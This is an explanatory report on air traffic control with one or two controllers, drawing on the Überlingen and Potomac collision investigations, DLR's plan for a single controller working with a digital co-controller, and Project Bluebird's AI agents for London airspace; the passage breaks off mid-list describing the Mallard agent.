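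Technicians were changing the sector layout in the computers that night. To do so, they switched the radar displays to a fallback mode, which removed the visual conflict warning, and then turned off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller knew that the fallback mode raised the separation minimum from 5 to 7 nautical miles, but nobody had told him that the visual warning was gone.

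| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:13 to 21:18 | Technicians switch the radar displays to fallback mode |
| About 21:15 | The second controller leaves to rest |
| 21:23 | The direct telephone lines go out of service |
| 21:29:50 | The 757 levels off at flight level 360 |
| 21:30:11 | The Tu-154 calls Zurich at the same level, about 64 nautical miles from the 757 |
| 21:33:24 | Controllers in Karlsruhe receive a conflict warning, then try 11 times to telephone Zurich |
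| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which a normal descent would keep the aircraft separated |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tu-154 to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Onboard equipment tells the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The 757's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The two flights were at the same level on tracks at right angles, much like the crossing pair in the first section. According to the BFU, the controller could easily have solved the conflict alone if he had seen it earlier. He missed it because he was handling a delayed Airbus on approach to Friedrichshafen. Neither he nor the second controller had expected that flight when the second controller left. The Airbus was on a different radio frequency, so he had to move between two workstations, whose radar screens had different scales. He also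 tried several times to telephone Friedrichshafen, but the backup telephone system had a fault.

The visual warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, in time for a routine instruction. An audible warning still sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

### Two instructions that cancelled each other out

The onboard equipment, TCAS, exchanges signals between aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed it. The controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had issued no instructions. Instead, the 757's crew followed TCAS and the Tu-154's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

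The controller could not have known about the TCAS advice when he spoke, and his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. The 757's report of its descent overlapped with a call from the Airbus on the other frequency. A planning controller listening to the main frequency might have heard the report, but with 13 seconds left it was probably too late for a useful correction. A digital co-controller would not have received the advice either unless the aircraft had sent it automatically, which aircraft did not do at the time.

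The BFU names two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tu-154's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS advice. Two of the three systemic causes in its synopsis concern night staffing, and the third is the incomplete and partly contradictory rules for using TCAS. The maintenance work is not on this list, although the analysis discusses the lost warning and the poor briefing at length. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the Swiss service provider, Skyguide, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

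### Washington, 29 January 2025

A regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport at 20:48 local time, killing all 67 people on board. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report on the accident.

The airport's tower has a local control position for aircraft using the runways and a helicopter control position for helicopters and other visual traffic. One controller was doing both jobs. Under the tower's procedures, the positions should normally be separate until 21:30 on weekdays, but a supervisor could combine them after considering traffic, weather and staffing. They had been combined since 15:40, and had been separate for only about 80 minutes that day.

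Unlike in Zurich, qualified help was close by. The supervisor said afterwards that he had enough staff to separate the positions, and three certified controllers were on a break. The controller also had an assistant, whose duties included warning him of traffic conflicts, and the supervisor was in the room.

The controller's workload was rising. He had eight aircraft on his frequencies 20 minutes before the collision and 12, including five helicopters, about 90 seconds before it. His radio transmissions increased from about 4.5 to 7.7 per minute. The combined position still used separate frequencies for airplanes and helicopters, so the two crews could hear him but not each other.

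About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. The instructor pilot reported it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which the crew itself keeps clear of the other aircraft. The jet was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark, and the NTSB found that the pilot had not positively identified it. The controller approved the request and turned to other traffic. He intended to warn the jet's crew about the helicopter but never did.

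A conflict alert activated about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during the instruction, so the crew did not hear the words "pass behind". The jet's crew saw the helicopter only about a second before impact.

### How much the combined position mattered

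The NTSB does not assign percentages to the causes, but its wording and order give some indication of their weight.

| Factor | Place in the NTSB's findings |
|---|---|
| Helicopter route close to a runway approach, without regular review or action on known risks | Probable cause, named first |
| Overreliance on visual separation | Probable cause, named with the route |
| Ineffective visual separation by the helicopter's crew | Also causal |
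| High workload of the combined position, and no process for assessing risk during the shift | Additional causal factors |
| Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter error, so that the crew flew above the route's maximum altitude | Also causal |
| High arrival rate and limited onboard alerts, among others | Contributing factors |

The combined position is therefore a cause in its own right, in the same category as the altimetry problem, but the Board lists the design of the route and the reliance on visual separation first. Likewise, most of its 50 recommendations concern matters such as routes, equipment and safety management. The Board wants supervisors to record their reasons for combining any position with local control, as the tower had required for the helicopter position until June 2024. It does not ask the FAA to ban combined positions.

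A separate helicopter controller would have had more time to describe the jet's path and to follow up. But that controller would probably have used visual separation too, since a former operations manager said the tower relied on pilots to apply it "99% of the time". Splitting the positions also creates work. One controller preferred to combine them in light traffic because he didn't have to coordinate with a second person and had a fuller picture. Others valued having a second person watching and being able to handle a sudden influx of helicopters.

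### What the second person does, and what an AI could take over

The two accidents support four safety functions, though not equally strongly.

| Function | Evidence | Could an AI do it? | What could remove it during a technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking | In Zurich, nobody else was watching the two flights | Largely, by detecting conflicts and questioning instructions | Loss of radar or flight-plan processing |
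| Coordination | The Zurich controller spent scarce time on telephone calls | Yes for routine messages, less so for improvised solutions | Loss of telephone or data links |
| Absorbing a surge | Both controllers had to divide their attention between two groups of traffic | Yes, but only with authority to act at Level 2 | Loss of the AI, which returns its work to the human |
| Noticing overload | People nearby did not step in at either place | It could count aircraft and radio calls, but people would have to provide the relief | Loss of traffic data or radio monitoring |

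The evidence for cross-checking is strongest. In May 2001, the same Zurich controller had been working alone when he misjudged the separation needed for one aircraft to pass through another's level. The BFU saw a parallel with the accident because no colleague was there to catch his error in either case. But a second person can catch a mistake only while watching the right traffic, and in Washington the assistant was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the jet and the helicopter converged.

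Software would not be distracted in that way. In Zurich, even the conventional warning would probably have been enough, but the maintenance work had disabled it. An AI that relied on the same computer connection would have been disabled too. The fallback display still showed both aircraft, so a human colleague could have spotted the conflict.

This shared dependence can outweigh an AI's greater accuracy. Suppose the warning software is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, and a human colleague independently misses one conflict in ten. Both protections then fail for 0.1 per cent of conflicts. If an AI replaces the colleague and fails whenever the warning software does, both fail for at least 1 per cent of conflicts, ten times as many, even if the AI misses nothing the rest of the time. A developer could remove much of the dependence by giving the AI separate power, radar feeds and computers,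 but would also have to show that maintenance could not disable both systems.

The AI could have sent the Airbus's details to Friedrichshafen automatically if a data link was working. With the telephones out, the Zurich controller considered relaying the message through Munich and finally decided to ask the Airbus's crew to call the airport directly. He did not know there was a mobile phone at the supervisor's desk, and an assistant who did know failed to mention it. A second controller might have found a way around the fault sooner while the first watched the radar, but the assistant's silence shows that having another person present does not guarantee a quicker solution.

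To absorb a surge, the AI would have to detect conflicts and also handle either the Airbus or the upper airspace, including instructions to pilots. That is Level 2 work with a potentially high SWAL. Help also has to arrive quickly. Only 3 minutes and 38 seconds passed between the Tu-154's first call and the last moment for a normal descent. If a resting colleague had needed two minutes to reach the desk and another two to understand the traffic, the help would have come too late. A standby controller taking over from a failed AI would face the same limit.

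People were poor at noticing overload. The Washington supervisor remembered the tower working "one helicopter at a time" in the hour before the collision, although the controller had up to five on frequency. The supervisor had been in that role for almost two and a half hours, and the NTSB recommends limits on time in that role. In Zurich, an assistant sensed that the controller was annoyed with the technicians but did not ask whether he needed help.

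A simple counter might have done better, without the brain and heart sensors that CODA can use. A counter set to warn the supervisor whenever ten aircraft were on frequency would have done so about 13 minutes before the Washington collision. The controller later said that he had begun to feel "a little overwhelmed" at around that time. Developers would have to test how often the same threshold caused unnecessary warnings on ordinary evenings. The warning would be useful only if the supervisor acted on it and someone was free to take over a position.

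### Why two accidents do not give a risk rate

Investigators study the shifts that end in accidents, not the thousands that end normally. Many sectors routinely have one controller in light traffic, so two collisions cannot establish how much risk working alone adds. The Washington collision is also a weak comparison for an en-route sector, because the tower controller was handling a runway, low-altitude helicopters and visual separation.

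The BFU mentions two reports of aircraft coming dangerously close during single-controller operations at Zurich, which worried the Swiss investigators and regulator. The centre replied that such operations were common internationally. Nobody had made an objective risk assessment, and the two reports cannot establish the level of risk without the number of hours worked and the amount of traffic.

Even with those figures, the result depends on the unit of comparison. Suppose sectors with one controller have one incident per 10,000 hours, and sectors with two controllers have two but handle four times as many flights per hour. Working alone then looks half as risky per hour but twice as risky per flight. It looks even riskier per pair of aircraft, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the traffic. A fairer study would compare one and two controllers in the same sector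 with similar traffic, and would include equipment failures and unexpected arrivals.

Zurich's written procedure for one-person working during the day required the supervisor to check the traffic load frequently and the controller to be able to get help in time from the supervisor or a controller in another sector. At night, the lone controller was also doing the supervisor's work, and no other sector was open. He could have telephoned the lounge, but the BFU thought he would probably have been reluctant to interrupt a colleague's rest.

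## DLR's plan for one human and a digital co-controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) wants one controller to run a busy sector with more tools than today, and eventually with a digital co-controller that itself sends instructions to aircraft. Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues presented the plan in *The Automation Evolves* at the 2022 congress of the International Council of the Aeronautical Sciences (ICAS). The Zurich controller, by contrast, worked alone at night with fewer tools than usual.

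DLR used the Karlsruhe centre, which controls upper airspace over Germany, as its model. Former controllers helped it sort the work into nine groups, such as monitoring, coordination and separation assurance, and grade how much of it computers already do. Automation was well advanced in collecting and analysing information but almost absent from deciding and acting, so the plan mostly concerns those two.

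### Three stages

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Executive and planning controllers | One controller | One controller |
| Work transferred | Software directs attention and selects information | The remaining human takes on both roles; software proposes routes and commands | The digital co-controller handles simple traffic |
| Responsibility | Divided as today | The human makes every final decision | The human supervises, handles exceptions and keeps primary responsibility |
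| Main tools | Eye tracking; aircraft labels that adapt to the situation | Conflict detection and resolution; command proposals; map of busy areas | The earlier tools and the digital co-controller |
| Working position | Today's radar display with additions | The same display, used by one person | Radar display and a second display for exchanges with the co-controller |
| Fallback | Existing alerts and displays (inferred) | Existing tools and radio (inferred) | A simpler function replaces the failed one, or the sector returns to stage 2 or 1 |
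| EASA level (inferred) | 1A | Mostly 1B | 2A or 2B |

Stage 1 should reduce the workload of the two controllers enough for one of them to leave. An eye tracker follows the controller's gaze, and if something urgent happens in a part of the screen the controller has not looked at, the aircraft there begin to glow. When a flight approaches the sector boundary, its label shows the next sector's radio frequency.

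The staffing changes in stage 2, but the human still approves everything of importance. In stage 3, the co-controller no longer needs approval for each action. DLR calls it DIRC, originally short for Digital Interactive Radar Controller. If an aircraft strays from its planned path, for example, DIRC would work through these steps:

1. It compares the actual position with the planned one and, if the difference is significant, informs the human.
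2. It checks whether the new path causes a conflict.
3. It calculates a new trajectory if there is a conflict, or a correction if there is none.
4. It turns the result into commands, each with a time for sending.
5. It sends each command by data link when its time comes, and compares the pilot's text reply with the original.

The human sees every action on the radar display and the second screen. Gerdes and colleagues also want the human to be able to give DIRC extra tasks and take over special requests.

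Nearly all the proposed fallbacks return work to the human. If the data link fails, the controller uses the radio. If DIRC cannot send commands, the controller reads them from a list and speaks them. If automatic conflict resolution fails, the controller drags a point on the aircraft's route until the line turns green. Each is manageable alone, but a single fault could trigger several at once. A return to stage 1 would also require a second human, whom the plan has removed from the sector.

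### Where the stages fall on EASA's scale

Gerdes and colleagues grade each task separately on the Level of Automation Taxonomy (LOAT), which has one scale for each of four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They do not use EASA's levels, so the EASA levels in the table are inferences and apply only to tools that contain AI.

Stage 2 is mostly Level 1B because the software proposes and the human decides. But the version DLR later tested also accepted requests from neighbouring sectors automatically if they caused no conflict. If machine learning made those decisions, EASA would classify the product as Level 2, even though the human still made every decision about separation.

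Stage 3 would be Level 2A if the division of work were fixed, for instance if DIRC always handled the flights above a certain altitude. It would be Level 2B if the human and DIRC could redistribute tasks as they worked. The 2022 paper is consistent with either classification, since it describes DIRC as a team member in some places and as a subordinate in others.

The paper is also unclear about whether the human must approve conflict solutions. According to the text, the human need not approve every one. But the LOAT grade for carrying them out in stage 3 is D4, which the taxonomy classes as "support"; automation begins at D5. A safety assessor would need to know whether DIRC can send a turn to separate two aircraft without anyone agreeing to it first.

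### Seven controllers, alone and in pairs

DLR tested stage 2 in autumn 2023 with seven controllers from Germany and Austria, who had eight to nine years' experience on average. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The controllers worked a simulated sector above north-west Germany, first in pairs and then alone, or the other way round. Traffic was at 40 or 80 per cent of the sector's declared capacity. The researchers analysed 47 minutes of each run.

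| Result | Pair, 40% | Alone, 40% | Pair, 80% | Alone, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | 1 in 4 runs | 0 in 7 runs | 6 in 7 runs | 0 in 7 runs |
| Controller's speaking time on the radio, per run | 395 seconds | 48 seconds | 608 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Flights leaving at the wrong level, per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |

The losses of separation are weaker evidence for working alone than they appear, because the comparison was uneven. The solo controllers had six extra tools, one of which highlighted any conflict due within five minutes. They could also send basic instructions to every aircraft by data link, and the simulated pilots answered about as fast as they would have by radio. Hunger and colleagues consider the data link the main reason for the benefits and say it would help pairs as well. This test could not show what the second human adds, but one that gave the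 pairs the same data link and tools probably would.

Errors in both conditions were also more frequent than in real operations, because the people playing pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately left mistakes uncorrected. In light traffic, the solo controllers made slightly more exit-level errors. The difference was not statistically significant, but Hunger and colleagues suggest that a planning controller might have caught some of these errors. The tool that highlighted conflicts did not highlight wrong exit levels.

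The workload results are mixed. Radio time fell by about 90 per cent at the higher traffic level, and the solo controllers responded faster to questions on the screen. Yet in a questionnaire after each run, they reported a higher workload than the pairs. In *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues attribute the extra workload to the number of new tools, and give this as the reason for moving on to a digital controller that issues commands itself.

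### From 80 to 125 per cent

DLR developed stage 3 in a follow-on project called LOKI. Bruder (2024), the project's scientific lead, described a series of workshops in which controllers set requirements for DIRC and then judged the designs, with a validation study to follow in autumn 2025. By then DLR had changed the "Radar" in DIRC's name to "Reliable".

According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), the human and digital controllers together managed up to 25 per cent more traffic than a sector's current maximum. DIRC took on some tasks independently and coordinated the division of work with the human as they went along, which suggests Level 2B. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that European controllers took part and handled the traffic "safely and efficiently".

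Neither announcement gives the number of controllers, the length of the runs or the number of separation losses, or mentions a test in which DIRC failed. The 125 per cent figure therefore shows what the team may be able to do when everything works. It is not yet comparable with the 2023 results, for which DLR published the method and the errors.

DLR reports only simulations and presents the findings as a basis for further development. The German and Austrian service providers, DFS and Austro Control, took part in LOKI. Single controllers already handle live traffic in some places, but without a digital co-controller. The Hungarian provider, HungaroControl, has one person in both roles for the airspace above Kosovo because there are so few flights.

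### Following flights instead of sectors

The Kosovo example comes from Finck's *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*. Finck, also at DLR, applies the three stages to flight-centric control, an idea first published in 2001. This approach removes the sector boundaries inside a large area, and each controller follows a number of assigned flights from entry to exit.

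This makes single-controller operations easier because fewer boundaries mean less coordination. But two aircraft in conflict may now be handled by different controllers. An algorithm compares factors such as fuel, distance and time to find which aircraft a change would affect least, then assigns the conflict to that aircraft's controller while the others only watch.

The display also needs filters. If six sectors with 10 to 15 aircraft each became one area, an unfiltered screen would show 60 to 90 aircraft, most of them irrelevant to any one controller.

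Finck considers stages 1 and 2 validated for flight-centric control. In simulations of Hungarian airspace, single controllers with conflict-resolution tools had a lower workload than in the sector-based version, and the same number of controllers could handle more aircraft. Stage 3, the next step, suits flight-centric control because a system that already assigns individual flights to people could also assign some to DIRC. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) describes research on a similar division of flights by Delft University of Technology and EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre.

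Finck adds a stage 4, in which the human no longer sees the flights that the digital controller handles. This would reduce the workload further, but it goes beyond EASA's Level 2, which requires that the human can monitor and intervene. It probably belongs at Level 3.

Flight-centric control would also change what happens when the digital controller fails. If it was handling 60 flights and 12 humans were on duty, each would have to take over five. Under sector-based control, one person would have to take back all the flights it was handling in that sector. Sharing out the flights is an advantage, but in stage 4 none of the 12 would have seen their five flights before.

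### One hundred seconds

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same level, 30 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, or 15 miles per minute. They will reach the 5-mile separation minimum in 100 seconds and meet 20 seconds later. DIRC has planned a descent for one of them, but fails before sending the command.

The human has to notice the failure, work out which aircraft need attention, choose an instruction and give it by radio. The data link is too slow because its usual response time in current operations is two minutes, according to Hunger and colleagues. Descending 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute takes 40 seconds. If the instruction and readback take 10 seconds and the crew needs another 10 to begin the descent, the total is 60 seconds, which leaves 40 for everything before the call.

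There is little evidence on how long this first part takes. Böhm and colleagues had four controllers and six other experts test two displays for working with the digital controller. A tone announced an event, such as a conflict or an emergency, and the participants dealt with it in about 19 seconds on average. They then looked back at the main picture and found about two-thirds of what had changed, which took them about 14 seconds. They noticed 88 to 100 per cent of the changes after a conflict, depending on the display, but only 38 to 56 per cent after a change of route.

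These figures are probably optimistic for a real takeover, because the pictures were static, the participants had one event to deal with, and the digital controller was working and explained the problem. The table below allows 20 seconds to understand a problem that the display has identified. The other times for noticing and understanding are assumptions, except the 40 seconds in the last row, which comes from the timing of the alert.

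| What the controller receives | Notice | Understand and decide | Instruct and descend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm that names the two aircraft | 5 s | 20 s | 60 s | 85 s |
| An alarm that reports only the failure | 5 s | 50 s | 60 s | 115 s |
| Nothing until a conventional conflict alert, 60 seconds before the minimum | 40 s | 20 s | 60 s | 120 s |

Only the first case avoids a loss of separation. In the other two, the aircraft would still be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they passed, but a missed call or a slow readback could use up that margin. Onboard collision-avoidance equipment would then be the last protection. According to Finck, conventional conflict alerts cover the next one to two minutes, so an alert set to two minutes would have sounded before DIRC failed.

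A silent failure is the most dangerous because the screen may still show the conflict as solved. Kirwan and colleagues examined this problem for an AI that proposes the order of take-offs and landings. If the connection between the AI and the display broke, the controller would keep seeing the old order. If DIRC failed this way, the controller might see a planned descent even though nobody was going to send the command. An independent monitor could check every few seconds that DIRC was still running, and the display could mark commands that had not yet been sent.

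DIRC could also act earlier. If it had to send every solution at least five minutes before the minimum, it would deal with this pair when they were 80 miles apart, and a failure just before that point would leave the human 300 seconds instead of 100. Forecasts are less accurate over longer periods, though, so some aircraft would turn or descend for conflicts that would never have happened. These unnecessary turns and descents may be acceptable, but DLR would have to measure them.

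### Can one person carry the traffic after a failure?

A controller who takes over from DIRC must handle the whole sector as well as the most urgent pair. Suppose the declared capacity is 60 flights an hour. At 125 per cent of that, the human and DIRC would handle 75. DLR's published tests of one person with the stage 2 tools reached 80 per cent, or 48 flights. If DIRC failed but the other tools still worked, the controller would suddenly have to handle 27 more flights an hour than in those tests.

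If the tools failed too, the gap would be wider. Hunger and colleagues cite an earlier study that assumed a second controller adds 60 per cent to a sector's capacity. On that assumption, one person without new tools can handle 62.5 per cent of the pair's traffic, or about 38 flights. Flow managers can hold back departures, but they cannot quickly reduce the number of aircraft already in the air.

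The service provider could limit traffic to what one person can handle after a failure. At 48 flights an hour, the sector would have a lower capacity than with a pair but need half the staff. The human becomes a less convincing fallback as DIRC allows more traffic. A claim of higher capacity is therefore credible only if the digital co-controller hardly ever fails or more humans are nearby.

### Keeping the skill to take over

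Causse and colleagues write that the known problems of automation include loss of skill and poor performance when people who have only been monitoring suddenly have to act. In stage 3, both problems would affect the person who has to take over. The Swedish controllers who tried the DEMA assistant also feared losing their skills.

Giving DIRC the simple flights makes the problem worse, because those flights give controllers practice and a feel for how traffic normally moves through the sector. A controller who deals only with exceptions has fewer normal cases to compare them with. Still, the division seems sensible, and participants in the display test did not expect DIRC to solve complex situations.

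The participants liked the idea of a boundary at flight level 365, with DIRC controlling everything above it, but they found a strict boundary unhelpful in emergencies. A controller who worked only below that level for years would lose practice in the upper airspace, which they would have to take over if DIRC failed. The supervisor could alternate who controls which part so that each person regularly controlled both.

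Controllers could also work some shifts in pairs without DIRC. If they did so one-tenth of the time, a sector would need 1.1 people on average instead of one, and the reduction from two would be 45 per cent instead of 50. This seems a small increase in staffing to keep the fallback usable. It is unknown how much practice is enough, and the DLR trial of 2023 could not have shown it because each group took part for only three days.

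### Too few controllers

The strongest reason for the plan is a shortage of controllers. Böhm and colleagues estimate that Europe is short of about 700 and attribute more than half of current delays to air traffic control. *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design*, another DLR paper, adds that service providers struggle to train enough people to meet demand and replace those who retire.

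Engel, Jung and Wozny (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"*, estimate that delays due to air traffic control constraints, particularly staff shortages, cost airlines about €1.9 billion a year in Europe. Employing controllers costs about €2.9 billion.

Hunger and colleagues calculate that single-controller operations could raise cost efficiency by 40 per cent, a figure they call theoretical, partly because it leaves out the cost of the technology. In the example above, a pair of controllers handles 60 flights an hour and one controller alone handles 48, so 60 flights would need 1.25 controllers instead of two, a reduction of 37.5 per cent.

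The saving across Europe would be smaller because many controllers work in towers or in airspace unsuited to the plan. If suitable sectors accounted for one-fifth of employment costs, a 37.5 per cent reduction would save about €220 million a year. Reducing delays could be worth more, but only if the freed controllers opened additional sectors.

DLR is also working on another way to deal with the shortage, more flexible licences that would let controllers move to the sectors that need them. Hunger and colleagues rate the potential of that approach as high too, but they prefer single-controller operations because these keep today's sectors and licences, and because controllers already know both roles. This argument is fair for stage 2 but weaker for stage 3, which introduces a digital co-controller that would be new to them.

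### Objections to removing the second person

IFATCA, the controllers' federation, took part in LOKI, so controllers' representatives could raise concerns during the design, but this doesn't mean the federation endorses a sector with one human. The plan faces objections about authority, jobs and the loss of a second controller to catch mistakes, and some of these have been answered better than others.

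The European Cockpit Association's principle that people must remain the sole decision-makers would allow stage 2 but exclude stage 3. DLR replies that people stay in control, but Finck's analysis shows why this is difficult to guarantee. If the human must check every decision the digital controller makes, much of the workload returns. Otherwise, the human controls only the decisions they happen to notice. If DIRC made 60 decisions an hour and each check took ten seconds, checking would take ten minutes of every hour, not much less than the radio time that the data link saved in the 2023 simulation.

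Controllers may also fear for their jobs. The podcast Global Airspace Radar presents DIRC as a trusted teammate that does not replace the human controller. This is true of the controller who remains in the sector, but the plan replaces the second one. While hundreds of posts are vacant, nobody has to lose a job. However, Gerdes and colleagues expect the plan to appeal to service providers because it could reduce their costs significantly, and that incentive would remain after the shortage ended. A service provider could answer this objection with a binding commitment on staff numbers, but not with simulation results.

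The objection that nobody would be left to notice the human's mistakes has a better technical answer. In the 2023 simulation, controllers working alone had no losses of separation when software highlighted conflicts for them. Software can therefore take over some of the second controller's cross-checking, at least for the kinds of error its designers anticipated. The simulation's software did not help with exit levels because nobody had programmed it to. A human colleague may notice a problem the designers did not anticipate, although the two accidents show that colleagues can miss problems too.

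### What the safety case would have to prove

A safety case for stage 3 would first have to deal with failures that affect several protections at once. DLR builds its system from separate services, so one can fail while the others continue. But every request passes through a central module, and the human and DIRC use the same services. If the conflict-detection service misses a pair of aircraft, DIRC will not separate them and the human's tool will not show them. At least one conflict alert would need its own data and computers. The safety case would also have to show that a faulty central module could not disable the radar display and the radio along with DIRC.

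Suppose five sectors each have one controller, and a sixth person stands by for all of them. That takes six people instead of the ten needed for two per sector. This arrangement works if DIRC fails in one sector, but a faulty software update could stop DIRC in all five at once. The service provider could reduce this risk by updating one sector at a time and running each sector's DIRC on a separate computer.

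If the tasks that DIRC takes over required more than SWAL 3 software, EASA's present cap on criticality would exclude DIRC. An argument that SWAL 3 is enough would rely heavily on the human as a barrier, so it would need measured takeover times. Hunger and colleagues list the failure of support systems among the open questions. A suitable trial would stop DIRC without warning at the highest permitted traffic level, with controllers who had worked with it for months. It would record the slowest takeover times as well as the average.

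The service provider would also have to define who is responsible for each flight at each moment. Gerdes and colleagues found no legal obstacle to replacing two controllers with one, but they also found no legal basis for a digital co-controller. Finck asks whether the engineer, the programmer or the head of the service provider would be liable for its errors. It would be reasonable to hold the human controller responsible for a decision only if they had the time and information to reject it. The records would therefore have to show when DIRC displayed each decision and how much other work the controller had at the time.

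Licensing would have to change as well. Controllers already qualify for both human roles, which may be enough for stage 2. In stage 3 they would also need to know DIRC's limits, recognise its failures and be able to control the sector without it. Simulator checks could test this as they do other emergencies. Kirwan and colleagues recommend adding the AI's status to the briefing when one controller relieves another, since the incoming controller has to understand the situation immediately. That briefing would have to cover which flights DIRC was handling and which commands it had not yet sent.

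## Project Bluebird: testing AI agents by the standards set for trainee controllers

Project Bluebird tests how well AI controls traffic by itself, whereas DLR's trials tested how one person works with a digital co-controller. The project is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic service provider), the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the University of Exeter. Its researchers built a simulation of the en-route airspace around London and let AI programs, or agents, control a sector in it. NATS instructors then graded two of the agents much as they grade trainee controllers. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that neither agent passed.

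### A copy of London's airspace

A digital twin is a simulation that draws on data from the real system it represents. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the London Area Control Centre, which has 32 sectors that NATS combines into 5 to 15 groups depending on traffic. NATS supplied radar tracks, flight plans, clearances and agreements between sectors for more than 20 million flights since 2016.

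The user chooses which sectors the agent controls, and the twin replays recorded traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the twin simulates its flight instead of replaying its recorded path. The radar picture updates every six seconds. The agent also gets a wind forecast, but not the "true" wind that moves the simulated aircraft. The agent can give 11 types of clearance, covering headings, direct routes, levels, speeds, climb rates and changes of frequency. A simple pilot program carries out the clearances after a delay, and researchers can make it misinterpret some of them.

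The twin simulates a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so an agent can practise for 1,000 simulated hours in less than a day.

### Giving each aircraft its own behaviour

BADA produces one descent path for each aircraft type and starting level, so it cannot reproduce the differences between real flights. An agent trained only on BADA's paths could memorise them and then perform badly with real traffic.

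The twin keeps BADA's energy equation, but for descents it replaces the fixed drag curve with

*D*(*h*) = *μ*(*h*) + *α₁φ₁*(*h*) + … + *αₙφₙ*(*h*).

Here *μ*(*h*) is the average drag at altitude *h*, estimated from recorded flights. Each *φ* is a typical pattern of deviation from that average, such as more drag in the lower half of the descent, and each *α* is the strength of that pattern on a particular flight. For every simulated flight, the twin draws new *α* values from a distribution fitted to recorded flights of the same type. It varies airspeed in the same way, and in climbs it varies thrust instead of drag. The energy equation keeps the random paths physically plausible.

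### How the team argues that the twin is realistic

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to the evidence for it. The main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. Four arguments support it:

1. The stored data matches the real world.
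2. The virtual airspace and its replays match the stored data.
3. The predicted trajectories match the replays.
4. The agents receive correct information, and assessors can measure and understand what they do.

Each argument depends on those before it. Keane and colleagues present the case as an outline of the evidence they still need, and do not yet claim to have proved it.

Some of the evidence concerns descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace. Descent is the hardest phase to model. The twin's predictions were off by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. The comparison used one week of traffic from July 2019, and Keane and colleagues report that the training data covered July to September 2019. Unless the developers kept that week out of training, the result may overstate the model's accuracy.

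An error of 566 feet per minute is still large for an agent that relies on the forecast, since it adds up to more than 1,100 feet in two minutes. For a realistic simulation, however, the twin has to produce the right spread of behaviour rather than predict each flight correctly. For the time aircraft take to finish their descent, the largest gap between the real and simulated cumulative distributions was 0.158, meaning that at some point the shares of real and simulated flights that had finished descending differed by about 16 percentage points. The team has set no pass mark for this gap, and for now judges it partly by whether the distributions look similar.

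The twin also simplifies some procedures. It has no holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at 220 knots or more as an instruction to fly at exactly 220.

### Rules, optimisation and trial and error

The two agents that took the exam choose their instructions in different ways. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from controller interviews and training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart and resolves conflicts. Another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level.

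Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and flight levels. An evolutionary algorithm searches for safe, efficient plans that deliver each aircraft to its agreed exit. It varies the plans, keeps the better ones and varies those again.

The project has also used reinforcement learning to train an agent that first copies examples, then improves by trial and error. One difficulty is the number of possible instructions. Headings in steps of 5 degrees alone give 72. Another is that such agents tend to make many tiny corrections, which would overload pilots and the radio frequency. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) reduced the choice to five simple actions and added a penalty for frequent instructions, which led the agent to act in short bursts. A separate program then combines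 each burst into one clearance, so four left turns of 5 degrees could become one of 20 degrees. In lateral navigation, the agent did about as well as one trained with 37 actions. That experiment does not show how well it separates aircraft.

### Mallard: trying a plan before using it

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an agent that combines rules with a search over simulated futures. Mallard is designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to each side. The two side lanes are 7 miles apart, and each aircraft should stay within 1 mile of its lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between aircraft in opposite side lanes.

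Mallard repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It plans the most efficient route for each aircraft, as if there were no other traffic.
2. It simulates the next hour with different winds and pilot delays. It also checks what would happen if radio contact failed and aircraft received no instructions for 15 minutes.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the aircraft's relative headings, speeds and vertical movements.
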